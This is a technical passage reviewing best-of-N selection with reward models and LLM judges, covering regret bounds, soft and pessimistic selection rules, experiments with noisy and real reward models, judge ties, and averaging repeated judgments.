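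Choosing N well limits the damage: the best choice balances the two parts of the bound and gives a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues also show that no selection method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √C × ε. The two rates differ considerably when ε is small. Cutting ε by a factor of eight cuts the guaranteed regret of well-tuned best-of-N by a factor of only four, while an ideal method would cut it by a factor of eight.

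Best-of-N matches the ideal rate under a stricter kind of coverage, which uses the largest probability ratio instead of the average. Suppose a comparator returns most of its responses at ten times their probability under the model, but a few rare ones at 1,000 times. If those few make up a thousandth of what it returns, average coverage is about 11, but the stricter measure is 1,000. On right-or-wrong tasks, the two measures are equal when the comparator returns only right answers, in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Both are about 3.3 for a model that is right 30% of the time. Because the measures agree, a well-tuned best-of-N is close to the best possible method on these tasks.

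### Why win rates lead to a kinder verdict

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, from March 2026, reaches a more favourable conclusion by redefining success and error. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. The later one measures success by the win rate against a fresh response from the same language model. It measures the reward model's error by how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about the winner in random pairs of the language model's responses, which is called the pairwise error. If only one of the two rates a pair as tied, that counts as half a disagreement.

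| | Average-reward analysis | Win-rate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss measured in | true reward | share of comparisons won |
| Error of the reward model | average squared error, ε² | pairwise error, p |
| Part of the bound that grows with N | √N × ε | N × p × log(1/p) |
| Well-tuned best-of-N | can fall short of the best possible rate | matches the best possible rate, apart from a logarithm |

A scorer can have a small pairwise error and a large squared error, or the reverse. For example, a scorer that doubles every true reward ranks every pair correctly, but its squared error may be large. If most responses are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors can put many pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero.

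The choice of loss matters most for rare, very large differences in quality. Suppose a system returns a response of quality 75 98% of the time and a disastrous response of quality 0 the other 2%. The disasters lower average quality by 1.5 points and the win rate by at most 2 percentage points. If they were ten times as bad, the average loss would be about ten times as large, but the win rate would not change, since a response can only lose a comparison once. Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-N rely on rare responses with large errors in reward, and these hardly affect a win rate.

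The more favorable result for win rate doesn't carry over to average quality. The win-rate paper proves that when rewards have no upper limit, a tiny pairwise error is compatible with an arbitrarily large loss of average reward, whatever selection method the developer uses. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot whose replies differ modestly in quality. Average reward is better for a system where a few bad outputs could do serious harm, provided that someone can quantify the harm.

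In both analyses, too many candidates can do harm, because each bound contains a term that grows with N. But the win-rate bound is uninformative for most current uses. In the running example, the scorer disagrees with true quality on a quarter of pairs. With only four candidates, the growing term is 4 × 0.25 × log 4, or 1.39, although a win rate can't fall by more than 1. If the unstated constant were 1, a scorer would have to misorder fewer than about 1.5% of pairs for the bound to be informative for best-of-16. The optimality result describes how methods compare when the reward model is nearly perfect, and it doesn't estimate the loss from using a typical one.

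Using a different system as the baseline can weaken the guarantee further. If the baseline system is up to L times as likely to produce any given response as the model being sampled, the growing part of the bound is multiplied by L. L could be very large for a benchmark that uses a fixed baseline from another developer, because two different models can easily write responses that the other would almost never produce.

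### Soft and pessimistic selection

Raising N in best-of-N gives the system more good responses to choose from, but it also makes the selection depend more on the highest scores. Several alternatives separate these two effects by sometimes returning a response other than the top scorer.

Soft best-of-N picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(t × score). At t = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as t grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Gui and colleagues use a version that replaces the scores with their ranks, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect the probabilities.

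Huang and colleagues propose pessimistic selection, which gives each response a weight of

max(0, (score − λ) / β).

The developer chooses β, and the program sets λ so that the weights average 1. The program never returns responses that score below λ, and it returns the others in proportion to their weights. With a small β the rule behaves like best-of-N, and raising β makes it more like a random choice. The program applies the weights by accepting or rejecting sampled responses one at a time.

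The four responses about compound interest illustrate the gains and losses from these rules. The responses had true qualities of 90, 70, 69 and 68, but a scorer with a persistent error scored the second, B, at 93. The table shows the expected quality under these rules with that scorer and with a perfect one.

| Selection rule | Scorer overrates B | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
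| Soft, t = 0.1 | 77.6 | 84.4 |
| Pessimistic, β = 10 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Random choice | 74.3 | 74.3 |

Neither rule corrects the error about B. They reduce its cost by returning A some of the time, and the price is a worse result when the scorer is right. (The settings are arbitrary, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better.)

Pessimistic selection has a stronger guarantee than best-of-N because β limits any response's probability to roughly R/β times its usual value, whereas best-of-N can multiply it by up to N. For a fixed β, the guaranteed regret doesn't worsen as N grows, and with the right β it reaches the best possible rate, √C × ε. Huang and colleagues point out that exponential weighting, when applied to everything the model might write, can miss this rate at any setting, and that rejection sampling from it can take exponentially many candidates.

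The win-rate paper proposes a simpler rule, which draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top N/M by score. With N = 64 and M = 16, it picks at random from the four highest-scoring candidates. M limits how much more likely the rule can make any response, however large N is. With the flawed scorer from the start of this section, best-of-64 had an expected quality of 58.0. Picking at random from the top sixteenth gives about 67.7 when N is large, because the bad responses in the top 1% make up 16% of what it returns, and that share stays the same as N grows further. The paper also constructs cases in which pessimistic selection has many times the win-rate regret of this rule, even with the best possible β.

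Each of these rules has a setting that the developer must choose. The best value depends on the size of the scorer's errors and on coverage, and developers rarely know either. With a pool of responses of known quality, a developer can try several settings and keep the best. The developer could also use that pool to find where V_N peaks for ordinary best-of-N, so capping N there is equally practical. The win-rate paper predicts that best-of-N will remain the usual choice wherever developers don't need performance to hold up as N grows.

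## Experiments with added noise and with real reward models

Adding candidates can eventually lower the quality of the selected response, depending on how the reward model's errors are distributed, which developers rarely know. Some researchers study this by adding a chosen type of noise to the scores and measuring how the known true quality of the selected response changes. Others use existing reward models to select from a fixed pool of responses whose quality is known.

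### Noisy labels in training

The best-known early experiments added noise to the training data. Dubois et al. (2023, *AlpacaFarm*) and Coste, Anwar et al. (2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*) flipped 25% of the preference labels before training reward models on them. With these reward models, best-of-N selection got worse beyond about 16 candidates.

Noise in 25% of the labels does not imply that a scorer fails at N = 16, because noise in labels is not the same as noise in scores. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the labels favor that response 70% of the time. It still wins most comparisons, so a reward model trained on enough labels will still score it higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but best-of-N depends only on their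 order. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough reward model, the flips would not change which response best-of-N selects.

Flipped labels do matter when data is limited. For closely matched pairs, a developer needs about four times as many labels to estimate the score gap equally well. The errors that remain after training are persistent, and similar responses may share them. A reward model that learned from a few wrong labels to score a certain phrase highly will always overrate responses containing it. Noise added directly to the scores, by contrast, is independent from one response to the next, and more training data doesn't reduce it. So there is no general way to convert a flip rate into the noise variance of the running example.

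In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias found milder effects from noisier labels. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used them to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained much smaller reward models on those labels, then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. For each amount of training data, they recorded the gain in true reward at the best N. This peak gain grew slowly with more data, closely following a + b√(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs and a and b are fitted constants. Increasing the data 22-fold, from 600 pairs to about 13,400, gives 54% of the fitted improvement between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and another 22-fold increase gives the rest.

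In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, but the same formula fitted well. The share of variation the formula explained (R²) fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest reward model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the next size up. The paper's theory also gives the same growth rate with noisy labels, multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise.

The result was probably milder in part because most of the wrong labels fell on pairs of nearly equal quality. Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, so a pair whose true rewards differed by 0.2 got the wrong label 45% of the time, and a pair that differed by 3 only 5% of the time. Uniform flipping mislabels obvious comparisons just as often as close ones. The two results also measure different things. R² measures how well a curve of a certain shape fits, so noisy labels could lower every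 peak considerably without changing R² much. And because the analysis uses the best N for each reward model, we can't tell from the fit whether noise makes the decline begin earlier.

### Noise added to the scores

In a simulation, Gui and colleagues added errors directly to the scores. True quality was spread evenly over a limited range, with a standard deviation of 1. They crossed nine kinds of error with six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, and simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each of the 54 combinations. They counted a curve as falling only if the drop from its peak to N = 512 was statistically clear.

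| Errors | Combinations | Average quality up to N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | rises in all |
| Normal, with size proportional to the distance from average quality | 6 | rises in all |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | 6 | rises in all |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 | rises or levels off |
| Laplace | 6 | mostly levels off |
| Student's t, 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | 24 | falls in all |

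Of the curves, 24 fell, 20 rose and 10 were flat or inconclusive. The results agree with the theory of error tails, except where the theory predicts a fall only beyond 512 candidates. For example, errors with 30 degrees of freedom should eventually bring selection back to average quality, but a developer testing 512 candidates would see only improvement. The proportion of falling curves does not show how often real reward models fail, because it depends on how many heavy-tailed distributions the experimenters chose to include.

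A higher correlation delayed the fall in quality and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and shrank the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, quality peaked at 128 candidates and then dropped by only 0.02 standard deviations, which few users would notice.

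Another twelve combinations used normal errors whose size changed steadily with quality. When errors were larger on better responses, quality was highest at 512 candidates in all six cases. When errors were larger on worse responses, quality peaked and then fell in four of the six. In the worst case, average quality peaked at 4 candidates and then dropped by 1.94 standard deviations. Since no response could be more than 1.73 standard deviations above average, the final selections were worse than random ones. At a correlation of 0.8, the scorer ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but quality still fell by 0.60 after peaking at 32 candidates. A developer who knew only the pairwise accuracy would probably have judged that scorer safe.

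### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Simulations show what each kind of error would do, but not which kinds reward models make. To find out, Gui and colleagues used a public collection called PPE, which contains 32 responses per prompt, written by four language models from 2024 and marked right or wrong. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming). For each of the 65 combinations, they compared the accuracy of the four responses the reward model scored highest with the accuracy of all 32.

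In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four were at least as accurate as the average. The other six were all on MBPP+, the programming task.

| Reward model | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
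| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, and the 95% interval for the fall was 1.8 to 10.0 points. Four of the six reward models did best with a single candidate, so selecting from more candidates made results worse.

These failures were also easy to detect without looking at the top scores. None of the six ranked many more than half the pairs correctly, and four ranked fewer than half correctly. Pairwise accuracy was about as good as the comparison of top scores at predicting where a smaller N would help. Given one case where it helped and one where it didn't, pairwise accuracy ordered them correctly 97.2% of the time and the top scores 98.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A reward model could in theory rank ordinary pairs well and still fail in the top 1%, but these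 data contain no clear example. With 32 candidates per prompt, a clear example was unlikely, because a flaw confined to the top 1% of scores would affect only about a quarter of the prompts.

Whether failures are rare also depends on what a developer is building. All six failures were on programming, so the failure rate was 9% overall (six in 65) but 46% on programming (six in 13). The wrong programs that scored highest tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. A reward model that scores code without running it may well reward these features, although the data can't establish that they caused the high scores.

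How well a reward model selects responses also depends on which language model wrote them. Among programs by Llama-3-8B, the four that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate than average. The other five reward models also improved accuracy for some language models' programs and reduced it for others', so even calling a reward model bad at code is too general.

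Capping N raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points across the six failing combinations, compared with always using 32 candidates. Gui and colleagues chose the cap using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. A soft version of best-of-N, tuned in the same way, matched this gain to within 0.1 points.

### Conflicting results on mathematics

Gui and colleagues also tested larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and each of 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount on either set. Without it, accuracy clearly fell in only one case, when the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the MATH-500 answers.

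Two further tests on the same answers are evidence against the obvious explanation, that nobody can grade an answer without the question. One test replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with a question that belonged to a different answer.

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
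| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question omitted | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

If the missing question were the cause, the third row should resemble the second. The main remaining difference is that the answer-only version presented the answer as a user's message, whereas the reward model expects a user's question followed by an assistant's reply. So a formatting mistake in the code around a reward model may do more damage than withholding the question. Poor ranking doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. On GSM8K, with answers only, the same reward model ranked just 56.9% of pairs correctly, and accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points.

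Yu and colleagues found a much larger decline on GSM8K, even though their reward models received the questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and the OASST reward model selected among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Chance can't explain the disagreement. When the intervals include variation across questions, the highest upper limit that Gui and colleagues give for any drop on GSM8K is 1.7 points, far below the 7.7 points that Yu and colleagues report. The choice of reward model can't fully explain it either, because both teams tested the 1-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. With that model, accuracy on GSM8K declined at large N in Yu and colleagues' experiment, while in Gui and colleagues' it fell by 0.7 points after N = 12, with an interval that includes zero.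 Yu and colleagues tested up to 512 candidates instead of 256, but the loss from a flaw in the top scores can at most double over that range, so this is unlikely to be the main reason.

The remaining possible explanations are the model that wrote the answers and how the answers were graded. Llama-3.2-3B is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B and probably makes more mistakes, and different ones, which gives a reward model more chances to pick a persuasive wrong answer. The answer format may matter just as much. Yu and colleagues told the model to finish with "####" and the number. One of their examples of a bad selection is a long answer that halves the wrong person's laundry and also omits that final line. If the grader accepts only answers in the required format, a reward model that favors long explanations will appear to lose accuracy whenever it picks a correct answer without the line.

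The BIG-Bench Hard result supports this explanation, because many of those questions have only a few possible answers and guessing should do better than 1.7%. So does the remedy that Yu and colleagues propose. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. It predicts unusual responses badly, so the size of its error is a measure of unfamiliarity. Picking the most familiar response, without using the reward score at all, gave 80.3% on GSM8K and 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard at N = 512. This measure has no direct information about whether an answer is right, but it should favour answers in the usual format. (Subtracting it from the reward score did slightly better on GSM8K, at 81.1%, but only half as well on BIG-Bench Hard.)

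A similar pattern appears in the MATH-500 failure. The top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, so a preference for long answers can't be the cause. But they were 2.6 points less likely to put the final answer in the box that the grader required, and 3.1 points less accurate than average. When the reward model was given the question, its top answers were more likely to have the box and also more accurate. These results don't prove that format caused either decline. Regrading the selected answers with a program that ignores format would show how much of each decline remains.

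### A judge choosing among similar answers

Unlike mathematics and code problems, most chatbot prompts have no right answer. Landesberg's main experiment used 5,000 chatbot prompts, with GPT-5 as the judge. Of the four responses to each prompt, two came from the same Llama-3.3-70B set-up, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. The responses were therefore similar in quality, which makes selecting the best one hard.

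The judge had a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27 and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Based on these figures, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement on which prompts got good responses. When Landesberg added easy comparisons by including a deliberately unhelpful fifth response for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart.

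He repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts. If the normal-noise formula held exactly, the last two columns would match.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

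They agree to within six points for every judge. The formula is less accurate on some other data. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a test suite for reward models, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. On pairs from another collection, HelpSteer2, the correlation was 0.62 but recovery was only 49.5%. Quality in those sets is probably far from normally distributed.

### Why the judge recovered 21% and not 27%

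In the main experiment, recovery was six percentage points below the 27% the formula predicts. The gap is probably more than sampling error, since the 95% intervals for the correlation (0.234 to 0.297) and for recovery (18.9% to 23.3%) narrowly miss overlapping. Landesberg lists ties as one of several causes but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

Ties could explain all of the six-point shortfall or very little of it, depending on whether they fall mostly among the better or the worse responses. Suppose a judge has only two grades but matches GPT-5's tie rate (66.5% of pairs) and its within-prompt correlation (0.267, measured on the grades themselves), and that quality and the errors behind the grades are normally distributed. If about 79% of responses get the lower grade, the judge often singles out one good response and recovers about 26% of the gain from four candidates. If 79%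 get the higher grade, with the same tie rate and correlation, it can only rule out a few bad responses and recovers about 13%. GPT-5 used about 20 different scores instead of two, so neither figure is an estimate for it, but they show that ties could be enough to produce a six-point shortfall.

Landesberg rounded the judge's scores to a 20-level scale and found that recovery stayed at 20.7%. This test doesn't rule out coarse scores as the main problem, because the judge was already using only about 20 values and the rounding could change almost nothing.

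### Comparing responses in pairs

If a judge gives equal scores to responses it could rank, asking it which of two responses is better should help. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, using the same GPT-5 judge that had given the separate scores.

| Method, choosing between two responses | Ties | Accuracy, counting a tie as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
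| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The improvement came mainly from pairs whose separate scores were tied. On tied pairs where the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 66.3% of the time when the difference was small and 94.1% when it was large. The 61.2% recovery is somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included the deliberately unhelpful response, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

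The benefit of direct comparison is less clear with four candidates. Comparing every pair of responses takes six calls, instead of four for scoring each response separately, and the program then returns the response with the most wins. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six on smaller sets of prompts, separate scores did better.

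| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Counting wins can reintroduce ties. If the judge's only error is in comparing the best and third-best responses, the top three finish with two wins each.

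These samples are too small to establish that pairwise judging is worse. With 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval for recovery was about 2.2 points either side of the estimate. If prompts in the smaller sets vary as much, the margin would be about 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40, while the first two methods differ by only 14 and 11 points, respectively. Using the same prompts for both methods reduces the uncertainty about the difference, but by an unknown amount. The 40 prompts also can't be typical of the main experiment, because GPT-5's separate scores recovered 80% on them but 21% in the main experiment. A developer choosing among four candidates has reason to test pairwise judging but not to assume that it will help.

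The same caution applies to the one test that closely resembles normal best-of-N use, in which a single model writes all four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 2.2% of the possible gain in that test, but with only 24 prompts, the margin of error would be about 32 points.

### Predicting best-of-N performance from a benchmark

A published accuracy score that predicts best-of-N performance would save developers a lot of work, since few will build a pool of graded responses for every reward model they consider. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that a reward model's accuracy on their test suite has a 0.87 correlation with its best-of-N performance. This is strong evidence that the suite can separate good reward models from bad ones.

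Accuracy is less useful for choosing between two good reward models. If accuracy and best-of-N performance were jointly normal across reward models, the more accurate model would also be better at best-of-N in about 84% of randomly chosen pairs, but in only about 73% of pairs whose accuracies differ by half a standard deviation. Among the leading models, with perhaps a third of the full spread in accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and best-of-N performance would be about 0.5.

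A correlation across reward models also doesn't measure how much any of them recovers. It would still be 0.87 if every model's gain from selection were half as large. It applies only to the values of N in the experiment, so it can't rule out a decline with more candidates. Averaging over tasks can also hide a failure on one of them. Nemotron-340B's loss of 7.6 points on programming would lower an average over five equally weighted tasks by only 1.5 points, which small improvements on the other four would cancel.

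## Scoring each response once or many times

A developer who can't retrain a judge can still use it to grade each response several times and then combine the grades. This reduces the errors that change from call to call but not the persistent ones. In the running example with 16 candidates, going from one judgment per response to eight raises the win rate by 3.7 percentage points if half the error variance is per-call noise, but by only 0.7 points if a tenth of it is.

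### Six ways to produce a score

Suppose a judge grades response A on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 25% chance of writing 7, a 60% chance of writing 8 and a 15% chance of writing 9. For response B, the chances are 45%, 50% and 5%. The judge's average score is 7.9 for A and 7.6 for B. The table shows the scores under six procedures. The draws are invented for the procedures that use sampling or other models.

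| Procedure | Score of A | Score of B | Calls per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy scoring | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Probability-weighted mean of the grades | 7.90 | 7.60 | 1 |
| Average of 8 sampled judgments | 7.875 | 7.625 | 8 |
| Most common grade among the same 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of the 4 judgments a second model rates best | 8.25 | 7.50 | 8, plus 8 by the second model |
| Average of three different judges | 8.00 | 7.67 | 3, one to each judge |

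Greedy scoring takes the most probable grade, which is 8 for both responses, so they tie. The probability-weighted mean uses the probabilities that the model computes for every grade before it writes one. It needs no extra calls and almost never produces a tie, but it requires access to those probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Averaging several sampled judgments estimates the same mean. A single judgment of each response puts A ahead 41% of the time, puts B ahead 17% of the time and ties otherwise. Averaging eight judgments of each puts A ahead about 78% of the time and reduces ties to about 10%. A majority vote over the same judgments usually produces a tie, because a grade of 8 is the most common for both responses.

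The word "voting" is ambiguous in this literature. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean adding up the scores from several judgments, which ranks responses exactly as averaging does. A filtered version first uses a second model to rate the judgments and discards the worst-rated ones.

Developers who average scores from different reward models first need to put each model's scores for a prompt on a common scale. Otherwise, if one model's scores run from −5 to 5 and another's from 0 to 1, the first will determine nearly every ranking.

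### What averaging removes

Let V_p be the variance of the persistent errors and V_c the variance of the per-call noise. If the calls' errors are independent, the average of k judgments has

error variance = V_p + V_c / k.

In the running example, the total error variance at k = 1 is 100, equal to the variance of quality. If half of the error variance is per-call noise, averaging eight judgments reduces the total to 50 + 50/8 = 56.25 and raises the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.80. If a tenth is per-call noise, the total falls only to 91.25 and the correlation rises to 0.72. The next table gives the win rate of the selected response against a fresh response from the same model, computed from the earlier formula with N = 16.

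| Per-call share of error variance | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | No limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.5% | 87.8% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 94.1% |
| Half | 83.5% | 85.5% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| A tenth | 83.5% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.2% |

In the middle row, the second judgment accounts for about half of the 3.7-point gain. On the quality scale, eight judgments raise the selected response's expected value from 72.5 to 74.1 in that row and from 72.5 to 72.8 in the bottom row.

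Generating more candidates could achieve the same improvement as repeated scoring. When half the error is per-call noise, 16 candidates with eight judgments each are as good, on average, as 27 candidates with one judgment each. The first option takes 128 judgments, and the second takes 27 judgments and 11 extra responses. When a tenth of the error is per-call noise, the extra judgments help only as much as one or two more candidates. Repeated scoring is therefore most attractive when responses are expensive to generate, when the pool is already fixed, or when the scorer has rare, large errors that make a larger N risky.

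### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Greedy scoring returns the same grade every time, which replaces per-call noise with a fixed error. In the example above, B's greedy grade is 0.4 above B's average, and A's is 0.1 above A's average. These offsets recur on every call, so a hundred greedy judgments would still leave A and B tied.

A judge can become more repeatable and less useful for selection at the same time. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. When the instructions asked for reasoning before the verdict, rerunning the judge changed the outcome on 18–21% of prompts. When they asked for the verdict alone, a rerun changed only 2–7%. However, under the benchmark's standard criteria, ties rose from 18.5% of prompts to 43.5%. (That version also dropped some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may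 not explain all of the difference.)

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical results, as the 18–21% figure shows. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that verdicts at that setting varied at rates from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reaching about 40% on the closest comparisons. These comparisons decide which of several similar candidates wins.

### How much of the error is per-call noise

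How much repeated scoring helps differs widely between judges and tasks. *MÖVE* compares the spread of ten scores from one judge with the spread of scores from three judges on the same outputs. For faithfulness to source documents, the standard deviations were 0.043 within a judge and 0.100 between judges. For noise sensitivity, they were 0.054 and 0.221. The variance within a judge was therefore about 18% of the variance between judges for faithfulness and 6% for noise sensitivity.

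These percentages are a rough guide to the share of error that averaging can remove. One judge consistently scored faithfulness higher than another, by 0.075 on average. That offset adds to the variation between judges but can't change which response a single judge selects, so the relevant per-call share could be higher than 18%. But an error that all three judges make adds nothing to the variation between them, so the share could also be lower.

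*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports far more noise. Over 50 repetitions on 29 questions, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated judgments of the same material. Its analysis attributes the other 55.3% to genuine differences in quality, which amounts to assuming that the judges made no persistent errors. If true quality accounted for only a quarter of the variance, per-call noise would make up about 60% of the error variance. (The paper's reliability coefficients give a lower noise estimate, 23–42% of the score variance.)

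A developer can estimate V_c, the per-call part, by scoring a sample of responses twice and taking half the average squared difference between the two scores. In the running example, two scores of the same response would typically differ by 10 points if per-call noise made up half the error variance, and by 4.5 points if it made up a tenth. Estimating V_p is harder because, unlike estimating V_c, it requires responses of known quality.

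### The average grade against the most probable one

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the probability-weighted mean with greedy scoring on pairs of responses where people had marked the better one. It used four judges, three prompt formats and five test sets, with and without written reasoning before the grade. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 combinations. The combinations share judges and test pairs, so they are not independent, but the advantage appeared in every format.

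The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test suite of 2,985 pairs, when the judge graded each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Reasoning first, most probable grade | Reasoning first, mean | Grade only, most probable grade | Grade only, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
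| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most probable grades tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response on 72% of those. Replacing a coin toss with a 72% success rate on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. A finer scale did not reduce ties. When GPT-4o could give any grade from 1 to 99, its most probable grades tied on 20% of pairs.

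The probability-weighted mean was less useful when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, because the grade mostly follows from the reasoning. GPT-4o's probabilities for the grades had a standard deviation of 0.103 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it gave only a grade, but 0.039 after it had written an explanation. The judge might have written a different explanation and reached a different grade, but the probabilities after one explanation don't include that variation. Sampling complete judgments includes it, so it can reduce noise that the mean leaves in place.

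Dropping the reasoning can make a judge less accurate. When Prometheus chose the better of two responses instead of grading each one, its accuracy on another test set, MT-Bench, was 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the mean, which lowers a response's score when the judge assigns some probability to much worse grades. This version was 0.4 points more accurate than the plain mean for GPT-4o and 0.6 points more accurate for Llama.

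### Sampling whole judgments

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes its own criteria for a prompt, criticises the responses and scores each one from 1 to 10. Each call grades all the candidates together, in a newly shuffled order. The table gives the average result across four benchmarks that test whether a scorer picks the better or best response.

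| Procedure | Average result |
|---|---|
| One sampled judgment | 67.9 |
| One greedy judgment | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 judgments | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 judgments | 71.0 |
| Sum of the best-rated 4 of 8 | 72.0 |
| Sum of the best-rated 16 of 32 | 72.8 |

The paper reports that 32 judgments score 3.1 points higher than one sampled judgment. A developer who already uses greedy scoring would gain 1.1 points for 32 times as many calls. An ordinary judge built on the same base model did no better with voting than with greedy decoding. It scored 67.8 with greedy decoding, 67.0 with one sample and 67.6 with a vote over eight.

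Filtering the judgments added another 1.8 points at 32 samples, more than repetition had added to greedy scoring. The filter is a second model trained on examples to identify judgments that picked the right response. This training adds information, so the filter may correct some persistent errors that averaging alone can't. Using only the judgment the filter rated highest gave 71.5, better than summing all 32.

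A simpler scorer still did better on the benchmark of questions with right and wrong answers. A scalar reward model with the same base as DeepSeek-GRM and compatible training data scored 66.7 in a single pass, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4 with 32 judgments and 63.2 with filtering.

*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) tested 28 reward models on responses to questions about videos and found that every type except scalar models could benefit from repeated sampling. DeepSeek's tests included a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a number directly. Its average rose by only 0.3 points with eight samples, because the number hardly varied even when the critique did.

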